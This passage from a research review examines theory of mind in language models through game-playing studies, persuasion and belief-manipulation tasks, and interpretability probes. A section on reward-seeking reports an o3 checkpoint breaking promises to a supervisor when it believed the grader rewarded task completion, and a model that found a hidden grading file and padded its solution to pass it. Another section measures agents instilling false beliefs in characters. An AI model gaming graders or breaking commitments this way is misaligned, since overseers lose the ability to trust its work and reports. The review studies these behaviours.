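Here r is the model's reward in each of t rounds, and r\* is the reward of the best player. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, the best player earns 1 per round. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns 0 on average and so has a regret of 1 per round.

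LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. Its regret was 0.971 per round, almost as bad as choosing at random, but would have been 0.048 if it had played the winning reply to each prediction. In game theory, the recommended strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern is to mix the three moves evenly, but this makes no sense against one that has played Rock fifty times in a row.

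Giving a model the right prediction did not ensure good play. Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.238 even when the prompt contained the opponent's actual next move, while a simple learning program that kept a table of what had worked had a regret of 0.083 without that help. A model can also play well without predicting accurately. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) had a regret of 0.074 while correctly predicting only 63.7% of the moves, although its regret was 0.906 against opponents that responded to its own play.

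The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap". The experiment is good evidence that a model's predictions may have little to do with its choices. But it is weaker evidence about theory of mind as this report defines it, because beating someone who always plays Rock doesn't require any idea of what they believe, and the learning program had none. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they care whether a model adapts, whatever the mechanism. Inferring an opponent's beliefs from their moves is harder.

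### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model can find out what someone believes and wants, and then use that knowledge. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the effects it knows. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and the persuader cannot lie.

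Suppose the proposals concern AI policy. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target currently favours C. The target dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust in AI. The persuader should reveal that A would slow development and that C would speed it up, and the target will switch to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B would slow development and increase public trust, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore loses by revealing everything, and also by talking only about A.

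In the baseline condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and wants. Here o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games, and people succeeded in 22%. The main condition hides this information, so the persuader has to ask for it. In this condition, people succeeded in 29% of games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not reliably do better than someone revealing facts at random.

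The main reason is that o1-preview didn't ask enough. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while none of the models did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. When Moore and colleagues changed the game so that o1-preview had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, its success rate rose to 80%. Adding a complete winning game to the prompt instead raised it to 60%. Each of these two rates comes from only 20 games, but the gains resemble the effect of the reminder about Mary, in that the model could use the information once the rules or the prompt made the missing step obvious.

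People did not do very well either. Some never persuaded the target in five attempts, and participants did no better when the answers were on their screen. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions. The task also tests memory, because it involves keeping track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and this may explain part of o1-preview's advantage in the baseline condition.

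*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's later model o3, then replaced the program with human targets. Some people played a role with assigned preferences, and others acted on their own views. The table gives the percentage of games in which the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, shown | People, shown |
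|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person playing a role | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with their own views | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 failed in the same way as o1-preview. Against people it did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game when it had to discover a role-player's preferences. People are easier to persuade because they mention what they want without being asked and may go along with the persuader when they lose nothing by it, whereas the program keeps its original choice in a tie. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, if told what the role-players were told in the hidden condition, would have agreed in only 2% of the games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. An agent's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that it has modelled them.

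Some of these figures are uncertain. Moore and colleagues excluded role-players whose initial choice did not match their assigned preferences, and kept 184 of 413 games. The 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has learned associations between mental states and behaviour without understanding how one causes the other. They also mention weak planning over several steps and a mismatch with an unusually unhelpful partner as possible explanations. The mismatch would explain o3's better results with people just as well.

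### Producing a belief without talking

A language agent can also change what others believe by changing what they see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested this with NCP-ExploreToM in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026). The agent receives a list of goals, including what certain characters should believe at the end. It pursues these goals by moving people and objects between rooms, putting objects into containers or changing an object's properties. The characters go wherever the agent sends them and believe only what they have observed.

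One example comes from the instructions for the human participants. Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is really in reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. The agent has to be with the laptop to move it, and can reach the goal as follows:

| Move | Laptop | Olivia | Where Olivia thinks the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
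| 1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room | Break room |
| 2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Cafeteria | Break room |
| 3. Move the laptop to reception | Reception | Cafeteria | Break room |

The last two moves only work in this order, because Olivia would see the laptop being moved if it went first. Some goals also involve second-order beliefs, such as another character, Liam, knowing that Olivia is mistaken. The agent could bring him to the break room with her and keep him there when she leaves, so that he sees her with the laptop and then sees it being moved after she has gone. A task can combine up to three such goals. All of them must hold at the end, but a move that achieves one may undo another.

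Slater and colleagues created 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings, such as a hotel and a military base, making 600 tasks. After passing two practice tasks, 40 people each did 15 tasks by dragging figures around a screen. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's statistics. A false-belief goal, such as Olivia's, contains at least one false belief.

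| | True-belief goals | False-belief goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 |
| People | 89 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0 |

GPT-5's whole advantage over people comes from the false-belief goals. The two Haiku models, which are the oldest and weakest, did about as well as GPT-5 on true beliefs but almost never gave a character a false one. This suggests that true-belief goals require little theory of mind. If the agent puts everything where it should be while the characters watch, they will usually have true beliefs.

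All the models, like the human participants, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, because it suggests that deceptive tasks are harder for models than honest ones. It is only mildly reassuring, because the scores measure ability rather than whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, and GPT-5's two scores are just 8 points apart.

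Slater and colleagues also found GPT-5 less robust than people because its success rate varied more between settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. With 120 tasks in each setting, chance could account for much of GPT-5's variation, so the evidence for this difference is rather weak.

The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly for 81% of the stories but achieved the goals in only 48% of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5 had no such gap, with 77% for the stories and 80% for acting. In 74 cases, GPT-5 achieved the goals in a task even though it answered at least one question about the matching story wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at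 problems presented as tasks to carry out.

On SimpleToM, however, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on awareness and 64.4% on behaviour. The results may differ because a model can answer SimpleToM's question about Mary's behaviour without considering what she knows, whereas NCP-ExploreToM states the required beliefs in the goal. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model also doesn't have to find out what the characters believe, because that follows from what they have seen. MindGames requires the persuader to discover what the target believes and wants, and o3 rarely succeeded at that against the program.

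### Acting on what a grader wants

Beliefs about what others want can also affect how a model behaves during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want, as long as the grader rewards the same behavior.

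Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

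The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The leadership's supposed preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so the late version was following the grader's preference in particular, not just any preference it had read about. On a set of coding tasks about matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, models from later in the run also tended to follow the grader's preference more.

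The late version of o3 thus used a belief about what someone rewards to choose its own action, without a reminder in the prompt. This is at most a limited kind of theory of mind, because an automated grader need not have a mind, and o3 only had to represent what earns a high score. The researchers also gave o3 the belief through training, so the result doesn't show that o3 could have inferred it. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might not believe an odd claim there, or might recognise it as a test. In some of their other examples, models looked for the grader's preferences on their own. One found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code to its solution because the file checked for it.

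## Can they infer what an opponent believes from its moves?

A player in a game can usually learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves, unlike o3, which had learned from documents what the grader wanted. Opponent modelling means predicting another player's moves, and sometimes its beliefs, from the history of play.

### Predicting before choosing

Early experiments with language models dealt mainly with moves. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could correctly predict the program's next move from round 5 onwards when asked.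 When the researchers prompted it to make this prediction before each choice, it began taking turns from round 6. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the same prompt later made human partners more likely to believe that they were playing with a person.

A model can predict that a program will alternate without inferring what the program believes, but another of Akata and colleagues' results comes closer to theory of mind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had betrayed it once. When the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The partner's moves were the same, but the prompt had given GPT-4 another explanation for them.

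Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around such predictions. GPT-4 writes down several guesses about another player's strategy and predicts the player's next move from each. It then updates the score of each guess:

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent trusts a guess once the guess's score reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row if the score starts at zero. In a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, the agent earned little or lost points until a guess passed this threshold, and earned a lot afterwards. In a game where two cooks make soup together, its advantage over other agents was clearest when the partner was competent. But a guess such as "this player always collects rock" describes a habit, so the agent could do well by reading behaviour alone.

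### Opponents whose beliefs are known

Researchers use programs as opponents because they can look up a program's beliefs, unlike a human's, and the exact probability of its next move. They write these programs to reason about the other player so that the beliefs are worth inferring.

Level-k reasoning is the simplest scheme. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a game in which two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player who names exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra points, and one who names 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 70. A level-1 player names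 68, the best reply to 70, and earns 92 points. A level-2 player names 66, and a level-5 player names 60.

Level-k players reason to a fixed depth but don't learn. The k-ToM programs of Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, do both:

- ToM0 estimates how likely the other player is to choose each option, and updates the estimate after every round. It attributes no beliefs to anyone.
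- ToM1 assumes that it is playing against ToM0. It works out what ToM0 must have come to expect, and so what ToM0 will do.
- ToM2 considers that its opponent may be ToM0 or ToM1, and has to learn which, as well as what that opponent believes.

Suppose ToM1 is looking for something that ToM0 hides on the left or the right. If ToM1 has searched on the left several times, it reasons that ToM0 now expects it to go left and will hide on the right, so ToM1 searches on the right. This uses a first-order belief, and ToM2 can also use second-order ones. *Theory of Mind*, another 2014 paper by the same researchers, explains that such tests need players who affect each other, because you have no reason to care what I believe if my actions make no difference to you.

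People seem to need theory of mind to beat these programs. Devaine and colleagues analysed 26 people who played the same programs under two cover stories, hide-and-seek with other players and a choice between two slot machines, with the same feedback in both. People beat the more sophisticated programs when they thought they were playing hide-and-seek, but lost to them when they thought they were gambling.

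### A round of hide-and-seek

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used k-ToM programs to test language models at hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse.

Suppose the seeker forecasts that the hider will choose option 1 with probability 0.7. If the forecast is right, the seeker's average earnings are:

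- for playing 1: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4
- for playing 0: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

The seeker should therefore play 1. Since the hider is a program, the researchers also know the true probability and can score the forecast by its squared error. If the true probability is 0.6, the forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, while a forecast of 0.99 has a squared error of about 0.15. Any forecast above 0.5 leads to the same choice and the same earnings, so a player can choose perfectly with a very poor idea of how likely each move is.

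Always answering 0.5 also gives an error of 0.01 here, although it doesn't help with choosing. A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat on error when the true probabilities stay close to one half.

The hider's belief is a separate number, the probability it assigns to the seeker playing 1. Researchers can score a report of this belief in the same way. The seeker could forecast the hider's move correctly without knowing this belief, for example by counting that the hider chose option 1 in seven of the last ten rounds and answering 0.7.

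A low payoff can be just as ambiguous. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) had 39 animals from seven primate species play a similar game with their zookeepers, who hid fruit in the hand chosen by a program. The animals tended to lose to both ToM0 and ToM1. An animal could lose because it doesn't model minds, or because it does and assumes that the keeper wants to feed it, so it keeps choosing the same hand to make its choice easy to predict. The researchers therefore had to analyse the order of the choices as well as the number of wins.

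### Better play without accurate beliefs

In the live games, each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each of six programs. Besides ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, these were a random player with a bias, a program that learns which option is rewarded, and one that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. The last is easy to exploit without thinking about beliefs. In one set of matches against it, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 every time, winning 49 of the 50 rounds. Against ToM2, the same model lost 13.0 points per match as seeker and 16.1 as hider, while the much smaller 3B version lost 4.9 as seeker and 11.1 as hider.

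The researchers had models describe the opponent's strategy, predict its move and name the best reply before choosing, with mixed results. Against ToM2, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points per match as hider and 1.7 as seeker, though the seeker gain could be chance. Against the program that switches after a loss, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. Some of the older hider prompts were ambiguously worded, but this cannot explain the drop as seeker.

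One possible reason is that a model does not follow its own prediction. A seeker only has to repeat the option it expects the hider to choose. In a separate analysis, Qwen2.5-7B named the right reply to its own prediction in 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, which is worse than guessing.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games, using the best reply to the opponent's actual move as the correct answer. As seeker against ToM2, the model went from losing 13.5 points per match to gaining 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Not all of this improvement carried over to a new opponent, GPT-5.4, against which the trained model gained 1.9 points as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

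A second version, which also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles against ToM2 as well. The researchers asked this version about six recorded ten-round matches. The table compares its errors with those of a constant guess of 0.5 and includes a result for GPT-5.4 from 24 other matches.

| Model | Estimate | Model's error | Constant's error |
|---|---|---|---|
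| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of the opponent's next move | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Opponent's belief | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | Opponent's belief | 0.027 | 0.013 |

Qwen's forecasts improved from an error of 0.168 before training but were still far worse than the constant guess. Training rewarded correct moves, not accurate probabilities, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to play without learning to forecast well. The test also used a different format from the games, and six matches is a very small sample.

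Training on the probabilities themselves worked much better as long as the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant. On a new set of matches, withholding this information raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Adding training examples without the information cut the error on prompts that lacked it by about a third, compared with equally long training that always included it. But forecasts for ToM0 got worse, and those for ToM2 were not reliably better than the constant. Qwen had thus learned to forecast a known kind of opponent, but was much less able to work out from the moves which kind it faced.

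### Giving GPT-5.4 the belief

GPT-5.4 might have done badly because it couldn't follow how such an opponent thinks, because it couldn't infer the opponent's belief from its moves, or because it couldn't use that belief when choosing. Xie and colleagues tested these abilities separately on recorded matches.

When GPT-5.4 was given the exact rules by which the opponent, a computer program, updates its beliefs, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases.

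GPT-5.4 could also use a correct belief when given one. In the prompt, the researchers gave it either its own estimate of what the opponent expected or the true value. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimate and in 52 of 54 (96.3%) with the true value. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement didn't come just from having a number in the prompt.

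Once the belief is supplied, only a short step remains to the answer, as with the reminder about Mary and the mouldy crisps. If the hider expects the seeker to choose option 1, it will probably choose option 0, so the seeker should choose option 0 too. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this would be enough. The 54 decisions also come from only six matches, and decisions within a match depend on each other, so they are weaker evidence than 54 independent decisions would be.

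That leaves inference as the weak point. GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's belief were typically off by about 0.16, while a constant guess of 0.5 was off by about 0.11. GPT-5.4 may still have learned something about the opponent. The opponents' beliefs must have stayed fairly close to 0.5 for the constant guess to do so well, so a report that moved from 0.5 in the right direction but too far could score worse than the constant. Asking for the belief did not reliably improve the forecasts of the opponent's moves.

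It is also unclear how well anyone could do with this information. GPT-5.4 had records of at most nine earlier rounds and no information about the kind of opponent it faced, so several explanations could fit the same moves. A small predictor trained on other matches with these programs had a forecast error of 0.019 from the same records, versus 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The moves therefore contain useful information, at least for a predictor already trained on such opponents.

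### GPT-5 against opponents of different depths

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They compared 2,099 runs of language models, collected between August and October 2025, with 251 people in two games. "Mentalization" is their word for theory of mind used to guide one's own choices.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who decides whether to inspect. The employee wins a round by working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't. The employer is a program that tracks how the employee behaves and accounts for what the employee expects it to do. The table gives the percentage of the 150 rounds that each group won.

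| Player | Choosing directly | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 53.3 | not tested |
| People | 54.5 | not tested |

Even the best players did only slightly better than tossing a coin, which would win half the rounds. Predicting first clearly helped all three models that tried it, but not necessarily because they understood the employer. Only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance. When it chose without predicting first, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is easy for the employer to exploit. Much of the improvement may have come from the models becoming less predictable.

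The second game was Rock, Paper, Scissors, with letters replacing the usual names because language models have habits in the familiar version. The opponent reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every level. It also did better as the opponent's level rose, while the others did worse. The comparison with people was not quite even, because GPT-5 saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds per choice and had to rely on memory.

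Sohail and colleagues fitted cognitive models to the record of play to learn how the players made their choices. A cognitive model is a set of equations for how a player might learn and choose. In one model, the player repeats whatever has worked. In another, the player tracks how often the opponent makes each move, and in more complex ones, the player also considers what the opponent expects. The researchers adjusted each model's settings to match a player's choices, then compared how well the models accounted for those choices, penalizing complexity.

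In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a model that simulates several depths of reasoning best fitted GPT-5's play. Sohail and colleagues followed that play round by round with a similar model, CHASE, which keeps a running estimate of the opponent's reasoning level. By this measure, GPT-5 most often played exactly one level above its opponent, whatever the opponent's level. For people and DeepSeek, this pattern was clear only against level-0 opponents.

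This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted to different opponents, and that repeating successful moves doesn't explain its play. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 believed, because the researchers never asked it what level it thought the opponent was. CHASE calculates what a player would believe if it worked like CHASE. The analysis of levels also left out the 45.4% of rounds in which CHASE's estimates didn't favour any level strongly enough. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score reliably higher.

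Even the best-fitting candidate model can be badly wrong. In the inspection game, a model that repeats previously rewarded choices fitted DeepSeek best when DeepSeek chose directly. But when Sohail and colleagues let this model play by itself, it worked in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. The best model for GPT-5 in that game, which accounts for the employer's expectations, reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and won, but it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 did so in 53%.

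### Told the level or shown the moves

In a study also from August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation, and infer the depth from them.

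In many games, players at different levels make the same move, so the move doesn't show how deeply a player reasons. For example, if a level-0 player claims part of a pile of items, a level-1 player claims the rest, so a level-2 player claims the same part as the level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar chose games in which almost every level they tested leads to a different move. The table gives the range of scores across the four models, using the past moves with the least random variation.

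| Game | Level described (%) | Past moves shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number from 50 to 70 | 49–91 | 81–91 |
| Auction in which both bidders pay | 54–93 | 10–18 |
| Demanding a share of a prize | 49–88 | 1–3 |
| Naming a number in a ring of five players | 41–87 | 55–66 |

When the prompt described the opponent, the models' stated beliefs about its move almost always matched their own actions. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted these beliefs from the models' reasoning. The low scores in the first column all belong to Sonnet 4.6, which was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials. It computed each best reply correctly but often stopped one step early, mostly against opponents at level 4 or above. The prompts also switch at level 4 from describing the opponent's thinking to naming its level, so the wording may have contributed to these errors.

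The scoring probably explains much of the apparent failure of inference in the second column for the auction and the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar count an answer as correct if it is the best reply to the opponent's ideal move, but the opponent's past moves vary around that ideal, so the best reply to its actual moves can be different. In the demand game, two players each ask for up to 20 points, and if they ask for too much in total, only the player with the lower demand scores, receiving 80% of it. A level-1 opponent ideally demands 19, so the correct answer is 18. But under the formula that generated the past moves, this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Against it, a demand of 18 earns 5.9 points on average, compared with 10.5 for a demand of 15.

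The same calculation for the auction gives 3 as the best bid against a level-1 opponent, one above the official answer of 2. This fits the results, since the models were within one level of the official answer in 78% to 90% of the auction trials. This kind of calculation also helps explain an odd result in the first number game. Against a level-9 opponent, the models usually predicted correctly that it would name 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they named 70 instead of the official answer, 50. Because the opponent's moves vary, 50 earns about 68 points on average, so 70 is the better choice.

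The high scores don't show that the models inferred beliefs, either. In the first number game, a level-5 opponent's most common past move is 60, and a model can correctly reply with 58 without considering why the opponent chose 60. ToM0 could do the same. Zhang and Sarkar found that models were more accurate when their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40.3% of such trials and 19.3% of the others. But it reasoned this way in only 6% of trials, and those trials may simply have been easier.

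### Why the findings differ

All three studies from 2026 suggest that language models can use information about an opponent when they have it. The studies differ on whether models can infer that information from the opponent's moves. GPT-5 appeared to track every opponent's depth of reasoning in Rock, Paper, Scissors, while GPT-5.4 reported its opponent's beliefs less accurately than if it had given the same answer every time.

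A difference in ability is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5.4 is the newer model and both used a medium amount of reasoning in these tests. GPT-5.4 played its live games of hide-and-seek with reasoning switched off, so those games shouldn't be compared with GPT-5's results.

The two studies differ more in their measures. Sohail and colleagues judged GPT-5 by its choices, and a rough idea of the opponent is often enough to choose well. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a number and penalised answers that were too extreme. GPT-5 might have done just as badly if asked for the same number, and GPT-5.4 might have looked impressive if someone had fitted a cognitive model to its choices.

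How much a move reveals also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, if a level-0 player is about to play rock, a level-1 player answers with paper and a level-2 player with scissors, so each level requires a different reply. Hide-and-seek has only two options, so many different beliefs lead to the same move, and each move reveals less. GPT-5 also faced opponents that stayed at one level for 40 rounds. It could have learned how such an opponent responds to its recent moves and exploited that, without representing what the opponent believed. None of the cognitive models that Sohail and colleagues compared describes exactly this strategy.

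Xie and colleagues propose games in which a player who tracks beliefs and one who follows simpler cues would make different moves. It would also help to have the same model play such opponents live and report each round what it thinks they expect.

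## What inside a language model keeps track of beliefs?

A model's answers about its opponent's beliefs may differ from what guides its moves. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out what guides them. Outside researchers can only do this with models they can download, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so little of this section concerns the GPT and Claude models discussed earlier.

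### Reading the activity and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the final layer, the list for the last token determines the next word.

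A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, w and b are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe accurately predicts from x whether Bob believes that a bottle contains beer, on stories it was not trained on, then x contains that information.

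Even when researchers can read a variable from a model's activations, the model may not use it. The researchers chose which variable to look for, and a list of thousands of numbers can hold a lot of information that later layers ignore.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two stories, replace some of its activations (the numbers it computes internally) in one run with those from the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) lists uses of the method unrelated to minds, such as studying how models recall facts or compare numbers. In steering, a related method, researchers add the same set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations for every story.

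### Noor's milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both probes and steering. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story has two versions, and Noor sees the swap in only one. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained probes on each attention head to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

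Many attention heads carried information about the facts. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy. These heads must carry more than the words "does not see", because each version has one statement that fits Noor's belief and one that doesn't. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also takes video as input.

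Zhu and colleagues then steered the models while the models answered two-option questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. Under "Both", a story counts as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
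| Mistral-7B, "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, "true for the character, false in fact" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The third row illustrates the problem with probes. The probe could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the activity in the direction it found changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about the facts masked the effect.

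The combined direction affected the answers, and the random directions show that an arbitrary disturbance would not have had the same effect. But the experiment pushed the models the same way in every story, towards the answer that contradicts the facts. Mistral's answers heavily favoured the facts to begin with, so the push corrected a bias. DeepSeek's favoured them less, and it improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, with no real change in how often it got both right. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answer, but it doesn't show how the model works out whether Noor is mistaken.

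### A few fragile parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked instead at the model's parameters, the fixed numbers it learns in training. They estimated how much each parameter matters for false-belief tasks from its average squared gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in that parameter. They excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary text and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value.

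Changing a selected set of Llama-3-8B's parameters, at most 0.003% of the total, lowered its false-belief score on Kosinski's unexpected-contents stories from 66% to 32% and its average over all story types from 62% to 49%. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

These parameters seem to support a general ability to locate things in a text, which false-belief tasks require, rather than store a theory of mind. The same changes also made most models worse at copying out a passage and answering exam questions. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models encode the positions of words. Jamba, which encodes position differently, scored slightly higher after the change. Some false-belief scores also rose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 18.5% to 54.5% on unexpected contents, though its average stayed the same. Wu and colleagues tried about 25 amounts of change per model and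 reported the most harmful, which probably exaggerates the damage.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which a model gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but if asked what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown", because the prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe.

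The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct in the most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three answered at least 88% of such questions correctly, and the experiments used only stories that the model got right.

The models label each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer as follows:

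1. While processing the story, it copies the labels "second character" and "second container" to the word "coffee", which also carries the label "second drink". The word "beer" gets the corresponding first labels.
2. When the question comes, it copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the last token.
3. Attention heads match these with the labels at "coffee" and bring back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
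4. Later heads use "second drink" to find the word with that label, and bring back "coffee" itself. This is the answer lookback.

The matching relies on ordinary attention. How much information the last token takes from an earlier token s depends on

exp(q · kₛ / √d)

where the model computes q from the activity at the last token and kₛ from the activity at token s, and d is the length of these lists. When the labels at the two places match, q · kₛ is large, so the last token takes its information from there. This may seem roundabout, but the model processes the story before it reaches the question. Labelling everything lets it answer whatever comes.

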